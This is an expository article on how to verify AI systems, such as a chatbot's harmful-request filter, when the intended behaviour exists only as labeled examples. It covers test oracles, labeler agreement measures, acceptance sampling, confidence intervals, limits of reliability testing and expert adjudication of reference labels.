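# Verifying AI behavior against intentions that can only be given by example

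## What it means to check a system that has no written requirements

Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements. For ordinary software this can be laborious, but the task is clear because someone has written down what the program has to do. Many AI systems do jobs for which nobody has managed to write such a description. For example, people want a chatbot to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They can usually tell whether a particular exchange went well, but they cannot turn those judgments into rules that a program could check, so they label examples as acceptable or unacceptable.

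The target function is the mapping from inputs to right outputs that people intend the system to compute, whether or not anyone can state it. It underlies their yes-or-no judgments. There is still disagreement about how definite it is.

One example is an AI model that filters requests to a chatbot, blocking those it classifies as harmful and passing on the rest. The company that runs the filter wants to know whether it works, but it is not obvious what evidence would show that.

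### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is a written statement of required behavior against which someone can check a system. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes a *security specification* as a document that sets out requirements "in a complete, precise, verifiable manner". A program that sorts a list of numbers has a one-line specification: the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as often as before, and no number is larger than the one after it. That line covers every possible input list. A few lines of code can check any output against it, and that code need not be able to sort.

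Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. NIST's entry *verification*, which follows the international quality standard ISO 9000, requires objective evidence for this. Validation means showing that the system does what its users need, whatever the specification contains. One of the definitions in NIST's entry *validation* refers to a stakeholder's "true needs and expectations". IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* explains in everyday terms that verification is about whether a team built the system correctly, while validation is about whether it built the correct system.

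Even a sorting program can meet its specification and fail the need behind it. Suppose the specification required only that no number be larger than the next. A program that always returned an empty list would meet it, but its users would lose their data. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on safety-related software, points out that engineers have no word for this kind of failure. The word "validation" also has more than one meaning. Many engineers use it for checking the specification against the informal need. But in IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, validating software means confirming that it satisfies its safety requirements specification, which those engineers would call verification.

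The AI field has not settled on what "verification" and "validation" mean. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing links verification to the specification and validation to the intended use, and adds that validation requires some insight into the user. It lists requirements that evaluators cannot make concrete enough to verify among the field's limits. In August 2026, NIST was still asking the public how to define both terms, alongside its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

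Checking a system against a good specification may become easy. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification, the mathematical proof that code meets its specification, into the mainstream. A model can write the proof, and its mistakes do little harm because a small trusted program rejects every invalid proof. This doesn't help the company with the filter much. Its specification would be "block a request if and only if it is harmful", and "harmful" has no formal definition that a proof checker could use.

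### The oracle problem

Software testers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. Testing a program requires running it on some input and deciding whether the output is correct. Testers call any means of deciding this an oracle.

Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* questioned what she called the oracle assumption, the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether an output is right. Most work on testing took this for granted. She defined a program as non-testable if no oracle exists, or if someone could in theory determine the correct output but would find it too difficult in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer they did not have, and others because they produce more output than anyone could check.

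Testing such a program is still useful, because a tester can often recognize that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. This kind of check is called a partial oracle. For example, if a program adds up the total assets of a large oil company, nobody knows the total beforehand, but any accountant would reject an answer of $300. The same accountant could not choose between two answers in the billions that differ by a few thousand dollars. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a program that identifies leap years, whose output can be checked against the condition that every leap year is divisible by 4. This check exposes a program that accepts 2023, but not one that accepts 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year.

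In their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define what it means for an oracle to be sound and complete. G(a) means that behavior *a* is right, and D(a) means that the oracle D accepts it. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that it accepts nothing wrong. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it accepts everything right. The accountant's check is complete but not sound, because it never rejects the right total but lets many wrong ones pass. Barr and colleagues call G the ground truth and remark that it "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". They also allow, as a philosophical position, that human oracles might simply be correct, which would make correctness "a subjective human assessment". That idea is odd for a sorting program but close to the normal situation for the filter.

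Of the 694 publications in the survey, dated from 1978 to 2012, 317 concerned oracles that come from a formal specification, and only 56 dealt with what to do when no automated oracle is available. In that situation the last source of information is a person, who may know of norms and expectations that nobody wrote down.

How much work this takes depends on how the test cases were made. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) compares two ways of producing false answers for testing AI judges. If a researcher takes a correct answer and changes a number by a fixed rule, a program can serve as the oracle by checking that the change is there. If she has a model write a false answer instead and the text comes out odd, someone has to read it to find out whether it is a genuine false answer or the remains of an interrupted one. Real requests to a chatbot are like the model-written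 answers, because checking whether the filter was right about a request means judging the request again.

Language models can now do some of that reading, so it is more important to know what a verdict is based on. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as the oracle for software, and found that just over half reach their verdict with no specification at all. They distinguish the mechanism that produces a verdict from the source of its authority, which is whatever someone would cite to defend it. An AI judge is a mechanism, and it may rely on a written requirement, on criteria that a person supplied, or only on what the model learned in training. Someone defending a verdict on a sorted list can cite the one-line specification, while someone defending a verdict on a request can cite people who read it and called it harmful, and perhaps a written policy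 that those people had to interpret.

### What nobody can define, and what one can still prove

The case against a full specification also applies to tasks that don't involve judging what is "harmful". Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) begins with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small program always stops and produces the factorial of its input. The proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the program exactly matches a mathematical definition. Albarghouthi considers this an unrealistic goal for neural networks, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognize a cat in an image or to translate English correctly into Hindi, which is why people use deep learning for these tasks.

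Defining the terms of a requirement more carefully still leaves terms that need defining. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, gives the example of a system that detects pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and the search for more basic terms never reaches one that needs no further definition. A policy for the filter has the same problem. If its author replaces "harmful" with "likely to help someone injure another person", then "likely" and "help" also need judgment. The policy may still be useful, since it can settle many cases and rule out some misreadings, but it does not give a program something to check.

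Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training data must count as part of the specification, and in some cases may be the only way to specify the function. They therefore want the data to be correct, complete and consistent, like any other requirement. Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve, because a set of examples contains nothing explicit about cases outside it.

The argument rules out less than it may seem to. Albarghouthi goes on to list properties that people can state without defining the whole task:

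- robustness, so that changing a few pixels does not turn a person into a cupboard;
- safety, for instance that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left;
- consistency, so that a network never places A on top of B, B on top of C and C on top of A.

Similarly, someone could require that adding an extra space to a request never change the filter's output. Such properties are worth having, but a filter that blocked every request would also have this one.

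In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) think it may be impossible to write a specification for a component that tells humans from other objects, so they propose specifying the whole system instead. For example, an autonomous car must keep a minimum distance from any object, and that requirement does not mention recognition. This works well for a car because distance can be measured. It does not work as well for the filter, because the corresponding requirement would be that the chatbot's answers harm nobody, which still leaves "harm" undefined.

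A system with no written requirements can still be measured against human answers. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, Berry considers a system that picks out images with stop signs. The requirement "Return only images that contain stop signs" is not "actionable", since nobody can use it to identify the right images. Berry therefore accepts what people do in practice as correct and builds a specification from three things: measures of how well the system matches people, thresholds for those measures, and facts about the setting in which it will work. In one example, the system searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. It returns 400 images, 190 of them correct, so it finds 95% of the images with stop signs, but more than half of what it returns is wrong. That may be acceptable if people will look through the results before using them to train another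 system, but not in a moving car, where the same errors would cause sudden stops for no reason. The same level of agreement with human answers can therefore meet one specification and fail another.

### A filter and 1,000 requests

Suppose that the company draws 1,000 requests at random from those that users have sent. Three labelers, people who judge cases, each mark every request as harmful or harmless without seeing the others' answers. The company then runs the filter on the same requests, with this result:

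| Labelers who mark the request harmful | Requests | Requests that the filter blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three | 25 | 25 |
| Two | 75 | 65 |
| One | 75 | 30 |
| None | 825 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

To score the filter, the company needs a reference label for each request, which is the single answer that the scorer treats as correct, whatever its source. A common choice is the majority vote, which labels 100 requests harmful and 900 harmless.

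The filter's miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through. It blocks 90 of the 100, so the miss rate is 10%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The same two rates apply to any other judge. If an AI model grades a chatbot's answers, its miss rate is the share of failures it overlooks, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good answers it flags.

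A single error rate does not distinguish missed harmful requests from false alarms. The filter is wrong about 55 requests in 1,000, or 5.5%. A filter that blocked nothing would be wrong about 100, or 10%, but it would miss every harmful request. A low false-alarm rate can also mislead. Harmless requests are so numerous that the 45 false alarms make up a third of everything the filter blocks.

These figures hold for the sample, and extending them to the rest of the traffic requires confidence bounds. They also depend on the choice of reference label, even though the filter blocks the same 135 requests in every case. If the company counts a request as harmful only when all three labelers mark it so, there are 25 harmful requests and the filter misses none of them, but its false-alarm rate rises to 11%. If one labeler's vote is enough, there are 175 harmful requests, the miss rate is 31%, and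 the false-alarm rate falls to 2%.

All of that movement comes from the 150 requests on which the labelers split. Some of the splits may come from inattention, and others may be contested cases on which careful, informed labelers disagree. It is impossible to tell which are which from the votes alone.

### Measuring agreement between labelers

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases that two labelers label the same way. If the splits in the table fall evenly among the three labelers, each marks 100 requests as harmful, and any two agree on 900 of the 1,000, or 90%.

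That figure flatters them. Two people who each marked a random 10% of requests as harmful, without reading any, would also agree most of the time. Both would choose "harmful" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of requests and "harmless" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

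κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Kappa is far below the raw agreement of 90% here because most of that agreement comes from 850 easy cases, which both labelers mark harmless. Of the 100 requests that one labeler marks harmful, the other marks only 50 as harmful.

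Kappa depends heavily on how common the rarer label is. If each labeler had marked half of the requests as harmful, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. So a low kappa on a set with few harmful requests does not by itself show that the labelers were careless.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, applies the same idea to disagreement:

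α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Unlike Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of labelers. It also handles missing labels, and on a graded scale it can count "harmless" against "harmful" as a larger disagreement than "harmless" against "borderline". In the example, two labelers of the same request disagree 10% of the time, and two labels drawn at random from all 3,000 differ 18% of the time, so alpha is again about 0.44.

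Both measure chance-corrected agreement, not correctness, so three labelers who misunderstood the policy in the same way would score a perfect 1.

### Five views and three questions

People who have to check such systems anyway have taken five views of what verification can mean:

- A system passes if it makes few enough errors on a random sample of labeled cases, under an acceptance test, a rule that fixes the allowed number of failures in advance.
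- Experts should settle the reference labels by adjudication, a procedure in which they review a case, usually a disputed one, and decide on its answer.
- A rubric, a list of written criteria that often carry weights, should stand in for the one overall judgment.
- Verification should keep to the properties that people can write down, and either prove them or test them, for instance by metamorphic testing, which compares a system's outputs on related inputs.
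- Disagreement among labelers belongs to the target function, so a system should reflect the spread of human answers and not a single answer per case.

Three questions divide these views. The first is how disagreement among labelers affects a claim of correctness, including whether a filter can be right or wrong about a request on which informed people differ. The second is whether a model judge, an AI model that takes the place of a labeler, can supply the labels, given that it has its own miss rate and false-alarm rate. The third is whether success on known examples is evidence about any other case. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark to a 1969 NATO conference that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. That limit applies to running a filter on 1,000 labeled requests, which is a form of testing.

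## Accepting a system on a random sample of labeled cases

If nobody can define "harmful" but labelers can judge individual requests, the company can require the filter to agree with the labelers. It then tests the filter on a random sample of labeled requests, counts each answer that differs from the reference label as a failure, and accepts the filter if there are few enough failures. The company doesn't need a theory of harm or any knowledge of how the filter works inside.

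### The test set as a specification

Engineers who certify machine learning for aircraft and trains partly share this view. Delseny and colleagues count the training data as part of the specification. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes a dataset as, to some extent, an "enumerated" version of the specification. Engineers following its procedure still check every input-output pair against a higher-level specification before using it. The company has no such specification, so its labels have to serve as the requirement.

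A finite list of labeled cases is a poor requirement on its own, though. A program that stored the 1,000 labeled requests with their answers and blocked everything else would satisfy the list but be useless. The requirement must therefore cover the population the sample comes from. For example, it could be that the filter's answer differs from the majority vote of three labelers on less than 1% of the requests users send. A sample can provide evidence that a system meets this written requirement, even though "harmful" remains undefined.

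The choice of population matters as much as the labels do. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A careful tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and an equally careful one who reverses the proportions measures 86%. The accuracy would be 90.7% with the ratio of dogs to cats found in Germany, about 3 to 4. The system therefore meets a promise of 90% accuracy in Germany, but a tester can show this only by sampling in German proportions or reweighting the results to match them. Wiesbrock proposes that customers write down a probability model of the conditions they expect and use it as a requirements document.

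In software reliability engineering, an operational profile lists the possible inputs and how frequently each occurs in use. If P(x) is the frequency of request x, and F(x) is 1 when the filter fails on x and 0 otherwise, the failure rate is the sum of P(x) × F(x) over all requests. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues from this formula that two people can experience different reliability from the same model because they send it different requests.

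The formula also shows why a count of known faults is a bad measure. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Someone who attacks the filter and finds 50 strange phrasings that get past it has helped the company, which can now fix them. But the company can't tell from that count how often users get harmful requests past the filter.

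### A sampling plan and its two risks

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s for manufacturers who could not afford to inspect every part. An inspector drew a random sample from a lot, counted the defective parts and accepted the lot if the count did not exceed a number fixed in advance. Dodge and Romig called the chance of accepting a bad lot the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk.

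For the filter, the population of requests takes the place of the lot. The company chooses how many requests to label and how many failures to allow. The filter from the earlier example was wrong on 55 of 1,000 requests. Suppose the company has improved it and now wants to show that the new version fails on less than 1% of requests.

If the true failure rate is p, a random request is free of failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests are all free of failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants a filter with a failure rate of 1% or more to pass no more than 5% of the time:

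(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So 299 requests without a failure are enough. For a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This gives the rule of three: after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language descriptions into a formal modeling language for engineers. The system had no failures in 604 cases, which bounds its failure rate at about 0.5% for the mixture of prompts and models in the test.

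A plan that allows failures needs a larger sample. With c allowed failures, the chance of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, and so on up to c failures. Keeping that chance at 5% for a failure rate of 1% takes 473 requests for one allowed failure and 628 for two. The extra labels make the plan fairer to good filters:

| Requests labeled | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
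|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 2,550 | 17 | 5% | 90% | over 99% |

A filter with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, still fails the 299-case plan almost four times out of five. The plan is therefore practical only for a company whose filter is far better than required. A company that expects its filter to fail at half the allowed rate should plan for about 2,550 labels.

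The 95% means that, under this plan, a filter with an error rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a filter that has passed is 95% likely to have an error rate below 1%, because that probability also depends on how good the filter was likely to be before the test.

The 5% is a convention, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a stricter figure from how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. To justify release, a test with no failures must then raise the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, that takes 915 cases without a failure. The 299-case plan raises the odds by a factor of only 4.5, because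 a safe model would pass 22% of the time and an unsafe one 5%.

The company also has to keep to the plan it chose. Suppose it labels 299 requests, finds one failure, and decides to continue to 473 because a plan of that size allows one. A filter with a failure rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it rises from 5% to 7.6%. Extending the sample again to 628 requests raises the risk above 9%.

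Rules fixed in advance seem to be rare in at least one area of AI. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, which takes less memory to run, performs as well as the original. None came with a limit, stated beforehand, on how large a difference would still count as equal.

### Intervals for samples with failures

A company may want to know the range of failure rates that fit its results, and not just whether the filter passed. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, answers this for any number of failures k in n cases. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more would have a probability of 2.5%. In terms of the quantiles of the beta distribution, written B⁻¹, the ends are:

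lower = B⁻¹(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

upper = B⁻¹(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

When there are no failures, the lower end is zero. If the company needs only an upper bound, it can put the whole 5% on the upper side, which gives the zero-failure bound again. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI agents, relies on this guarantee to limit how often an agent below the required pass rate gets a passing verdict. The guarantee often makes the interval somewhat wider than it needs to be.

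For the original filter and its 1,000 requests, the intervals are:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All errors | 55 of 1,000 | 4.2% to 7.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 45 of 900 | 3.7% to 6.6% |
| Miss rate | 10 of 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% |

The miss rate may be what the company cares about most, but its estimate is the least certain because only 100 of the sampled requests were harmful. Since only a tenth of all requests are harmful, the miss rate could be almost 10% even with an overall error rate under 1%. To show a miss rate under 1%, the company needs 299 harmful requests without a miss, and it would have to label about 3,000 random requests to find that many.

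*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. Lumos is a programming language for writing specifications, for instance that a model's response to a prompt from a given distribution is safe with a probability of at least 0.99. Each specification is a program that draws prompts at random from a distribution its author has defined, sends them to the model, and passes each response to a judge, which may be a simple text comparison or another model. Lumos then computes an interval from the results, usually by the Clopper-Pearson method.

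In one test, models that can read images looked at simulated road scenes and answered whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. With 200 scenes for each kind of weather, the interval for Qwen2-VL's success rate was 78% to 88% at noon on a clear day and 3% to 10% in hard rain. An average over both kinds of weather would have hidden this difference and would have depended on how much rain the tester chose to include.

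Writing the population as a program makes it completely explicit and ensures that the draws are independent. But the result then covers only the scenes that the program generates, which may differ from those on real roads. The population also includes the way the model produces its answers. When Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.2 would keep email addresses private, sampling one response per prompt gave an interval of 94% to 99%. A tool that bounds the probability across everything the model could generate in reply to a prompt gave average bounds of 39% and 90%.

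### Failure rates too low to show by testing

The number of cases needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate a company wants to rule out. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 cases without a failure. If three labelers each spend a minute on every case, that is about 1,500 hours of work, compared with 15 hours for the 299-case plan. A bound of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million cases.

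Aircraft software engineers met this problem decades ago. Ricky Butler and George Finelli worked at NASA, where flight software had to have about a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculate that such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take an average of more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

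Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely, and a tester can run it much faster than it will run in use, the test may take only days. They also point out that someone has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. The filter seems to fit the exception because a computer can run it on millions of stored requests overnight, but judging its outputs is nearly all of the work.

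Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They ask what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their model of such ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of running for another t₀. Someone would need to see the program run for a billion hours without failing to give it an even chance of running for a billion more.

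Someone can start with a favorable opinion of the system instead, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers have time for 1,000 hours of testing and need a median time to failure of a million hours. They have to believe in the million hours almost from the start. Littlewood and Strigini consider other evidence that could justify this belief, such as a developer's good record, a mathematical proof, or backup systems, and find that each falls well short. For instance, if a development method has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

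Finding and fixing faults does not remove the difficulty, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each improvement tends to take more testing than the last. Littlewood and Strigini compared the total testing time for a command and control system with the average time between failures that the system had reached. The testing time was 22 times as long after 40 failures and 70 times as long after 130.

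In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the basic message of their article still held about twenty years after they submitted it. Some requirements had become even stricter. The protection system of one British nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, and a newly proposed plant required 1 in a billion. Faster computers had made much larger tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that they had only shown how much testing a given claim needs, leaving readers to judge whether that much was feasible. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

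### Setting the requirement to fit the use

Defenders of sampling can accept all of this, because most uses of AI do not require a failure rate as low as one in a billion. How reliable a filter needs to be depends on what it replaces and what happens when it fails. Littlewood and Strigini themselves give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot may reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. If the filter replaces human reviewers who are wrong about 3% of requests, an upper bound of 1% on its error rate is already an improvement.

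Kaur makes a similar argument about public tests designed to draw harmful answers out of a model, such as AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of giving none across all 520, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%, so a clean result does little to rule that rate out. Kaur concludes that for very rare and catastrophic harms, developers should stop asking for larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

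Engineers can also design a system so that no single component has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British guidelines for nuclear power, no one could assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate protection. The company could similarly add a second filter, but it could not simply multiply the two failure rates to calculate how often both would fail. Experiments with separately written programs found that they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests may well miss many of the same ones. The company would have to test both filters together on a sample of requests to find out how often both fail.

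A company can also label more of the cases where mistakes would do the most harm. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) recommends that a dataset for a car's software represent high-risk inputs more fully than others, so that the error rate on them will be lower. In testing, this is called stratified sampling. The tester divides the population into groups and decides how many cases to draw from each.

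Suppose that 2% of requests to the chatbot concern dangerous chemicals. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about 20 of them, and even if none of the 20 shows a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for that topic is 14%. If the company instead draws 300 requests from the topic and 700 from the rest, and finds no failures among the 300, the bound falls to 1%.

The company must then correct for the extra chemical requests when it estimates the overall failure rate. If the filter fails on 30 of the 300 chemical requests and on 7 of the other 700, it has failed on 3.7% of the sample. But chemical requests are only 2% of the traffic, so the estimate for all requests is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%. Zhao notes that this kind of reweighting lets testers use one set of tests both to find faults and to estimate how often users will encounter them.

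Stratified sampling works only with groups that the company can recognize before labeling. The company cannot draw 299 harmful requests directly, because it doesn't know which requests are harmful until they are labeled. It can sort requests by topic, language, or filter score, and label more requests from the groups that look risky.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

All of these calculations treat the labeled cases as independent draws. That assumption fails if, say, 10 of the requests are one user's attempts to reword the same question, because a filter that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of related cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 299 requests count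 as about 157 independent ones and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions in popular tests of language models could make the standard error more than three times as large. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions.

Related cases can also make it unclear what a failure rate refers to. Kaur cites a report by Anthropic, an AI company, on its model Claude 2. Testers gave the model 328 prompts, and four of them produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is what matters to a user.

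The guarantee covers only the population that the company sampled. Without further assumptions, it sets no limit on the failure rate in a different population. It also depends on the reference labels being correct. If 1% of the labels were wrong, even a perfect filter would appear to fail at least once in about 95% of 299-case samples. The scoring procedure must also be correct. In a small experiment with one model and one set of mathematics problems, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text, and the measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%.

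Finally, the filter must not have been adjusted to fit the sample. If the company corrects the failures it finds and runs the filter on the same requests again, a clean result shows only that it corrected those failures. Littlewood and Strigini add that a correction can introduce a new fault of any size, so the cases a program handled well before the change cannot simply count as evidence for the new version.

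A fresh sample for every version solves only part of this problem. Suppose the company tests 14 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, using 299 new requests for each. Every version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. To keep that chance at 5%, the company would have to require each version to handle 561 requests without a failure, instead of 299.

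## Letting experts settle the right answer

An acceptance test takes the reference labels as given. In the running example, a majority vote decided them, even for the 150 requests on which the labelers disagreed, and nobody looked at those requests again. With adjudication, experts review such requests, discuss them if necessary, and decide which label the company should use to score the filter.

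### The case for expert judgment

If no rule separates harmful requests from harmless ones, people's judgments about particular requests are the only evidence of what they intend a filter to block, and some judgments are better evidence than others. A labeler may overlook a detail, misread the policy, or not know what a chemical is used for. A specialist who has time to think and hears a colleague's objections is less likely to make these mistakes. When the specialist's judgment differs from a quick vote among labelers, the people who wanted the filter would presumably want it to follow the specialist.

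Law and medicine already let experts settle the right answer. Legislators use terms such as "reasonable care" that nobody can define completely, and judges decide what those terms require in a particular case after hearing both sides. In medicine, researchers often score a new test against the diagnosis of a panel of specialists.

In an influential AI study of eye disease, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic damage on a five-point scale. They first worked alone, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed. Measured against the final grades, each specialist alone had missed 18% to 26% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote missed 11.9%. In the cases the majority vote missed, at least two of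 the three had initially graded the disease too low, and only the discussion corrected them.

This comparison favors discussion by design, because the final grades were also the standard for counting misses. But the causes of the errors make the improvement believable, because graders can see something like a dust spot once somebody points it out. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority differed from the final grade. The most common causes were overlooked microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels (36%), and artifacts such as dust on the lens (20%).

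The discussions also changed what the grades meant, so adjudicators partly define the question they are answering. The standard definitions left gray areas, and many disagreements disappeared after the three specialists agreed on more precise definitions. For example, some specialists had been referring patients whose fatty deposits were up to twice as far from the center of the retina as the protocol allowed.

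### An adjudication protocol step by step

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested an AI system that answers questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from years of hospital records. Some questions need a single fact, and others need a judgment on whether a patient is eligible for a therapy. To get reference labels for 500 pairs of a patient and a question, they followed these steps:

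1. Two of four oncologists answered each question from the records, without seeing each other's answers or any output of the AI system. They could abstain if the records did not support an answer.
2. The researchers compared the two answers. The oncologists agreed on 326 pairs, and their shared answer became the reference label.
3. A senior hematologist reviewed the conflicts, with both answers, the cited evidence and any comments side by side, and could choose either answer or give a new one.
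4. The hematologist recorded what kind of disagreement each conflict was.
5. The resulting labels then stayed fixed as the standard for every system in the comparison.

Adjudication settled 143 pairs. Another 31 were dropped, nearly all because both oncologists had abstained, which left 469 for the test. Dropping cases narrows what a test can show, so if the filter company discards requests that its experts cannot decide, its measured error rate no longer covers all the requests that users send.

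Records of the kind of disagreement showed that in about three quarters of the adjudicated pairs, the two answers meant the same thing or differed in a way that would not affect a clinical decision. Only 12 pairs had answers with different consequences for treatment.

Setting the labels in advance prevents people from reinterpreting them once they know what the system answered. After one run, the hematologist reviewed all 115 answers that differed from the reference. In 11 cases the system was right and the reference label was wrong, and in 39 both answers were defensible. Correcting the 11 labels would have raised the system's score, but nobody had checked the matching answers for mistakes.

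*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) uses adjudication to decide whether a chatbot's answers to questions in Chinese are safe, a problem close to the filter's. Three AI models make the first judgments. Three safety experts then check samples blind, both where the models agree and where they disagree. If the experts cannot agree on a case, they discuss it with the relevant policy at hand and record a final label and a confidence level.

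### What a majority vote gains

Experts are expensive, so the company may prefer to collect more votes from ordinary labelers. Suppose each labeler is right about 85% of requests and makes mistakes independently of the others. The majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 ≈ 0.94

If three labelers make mistakes independently and each is right 85% of the time, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. With five labelers, it would be right 97% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument about group decisions in 1785. The same argument shows that voting lowers accuracy on requests that most people misjudge. If each labeler has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three has a 35% chance.

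The gain also depends on the labelers making their mistakes independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 85% of the time, just like each of them alone. Now suppose they share a mistake on 10% of requests, perhaps because none of them knows a certain slang term, and err independently on the rest. To be right 85% of the time overall, each must be right on about 94.4% of the remaining requests. The majority is then right on about 99.1% of those, or about 89% of all requests. Adding more labelers who share the same mistakes could not raise this above 90%.

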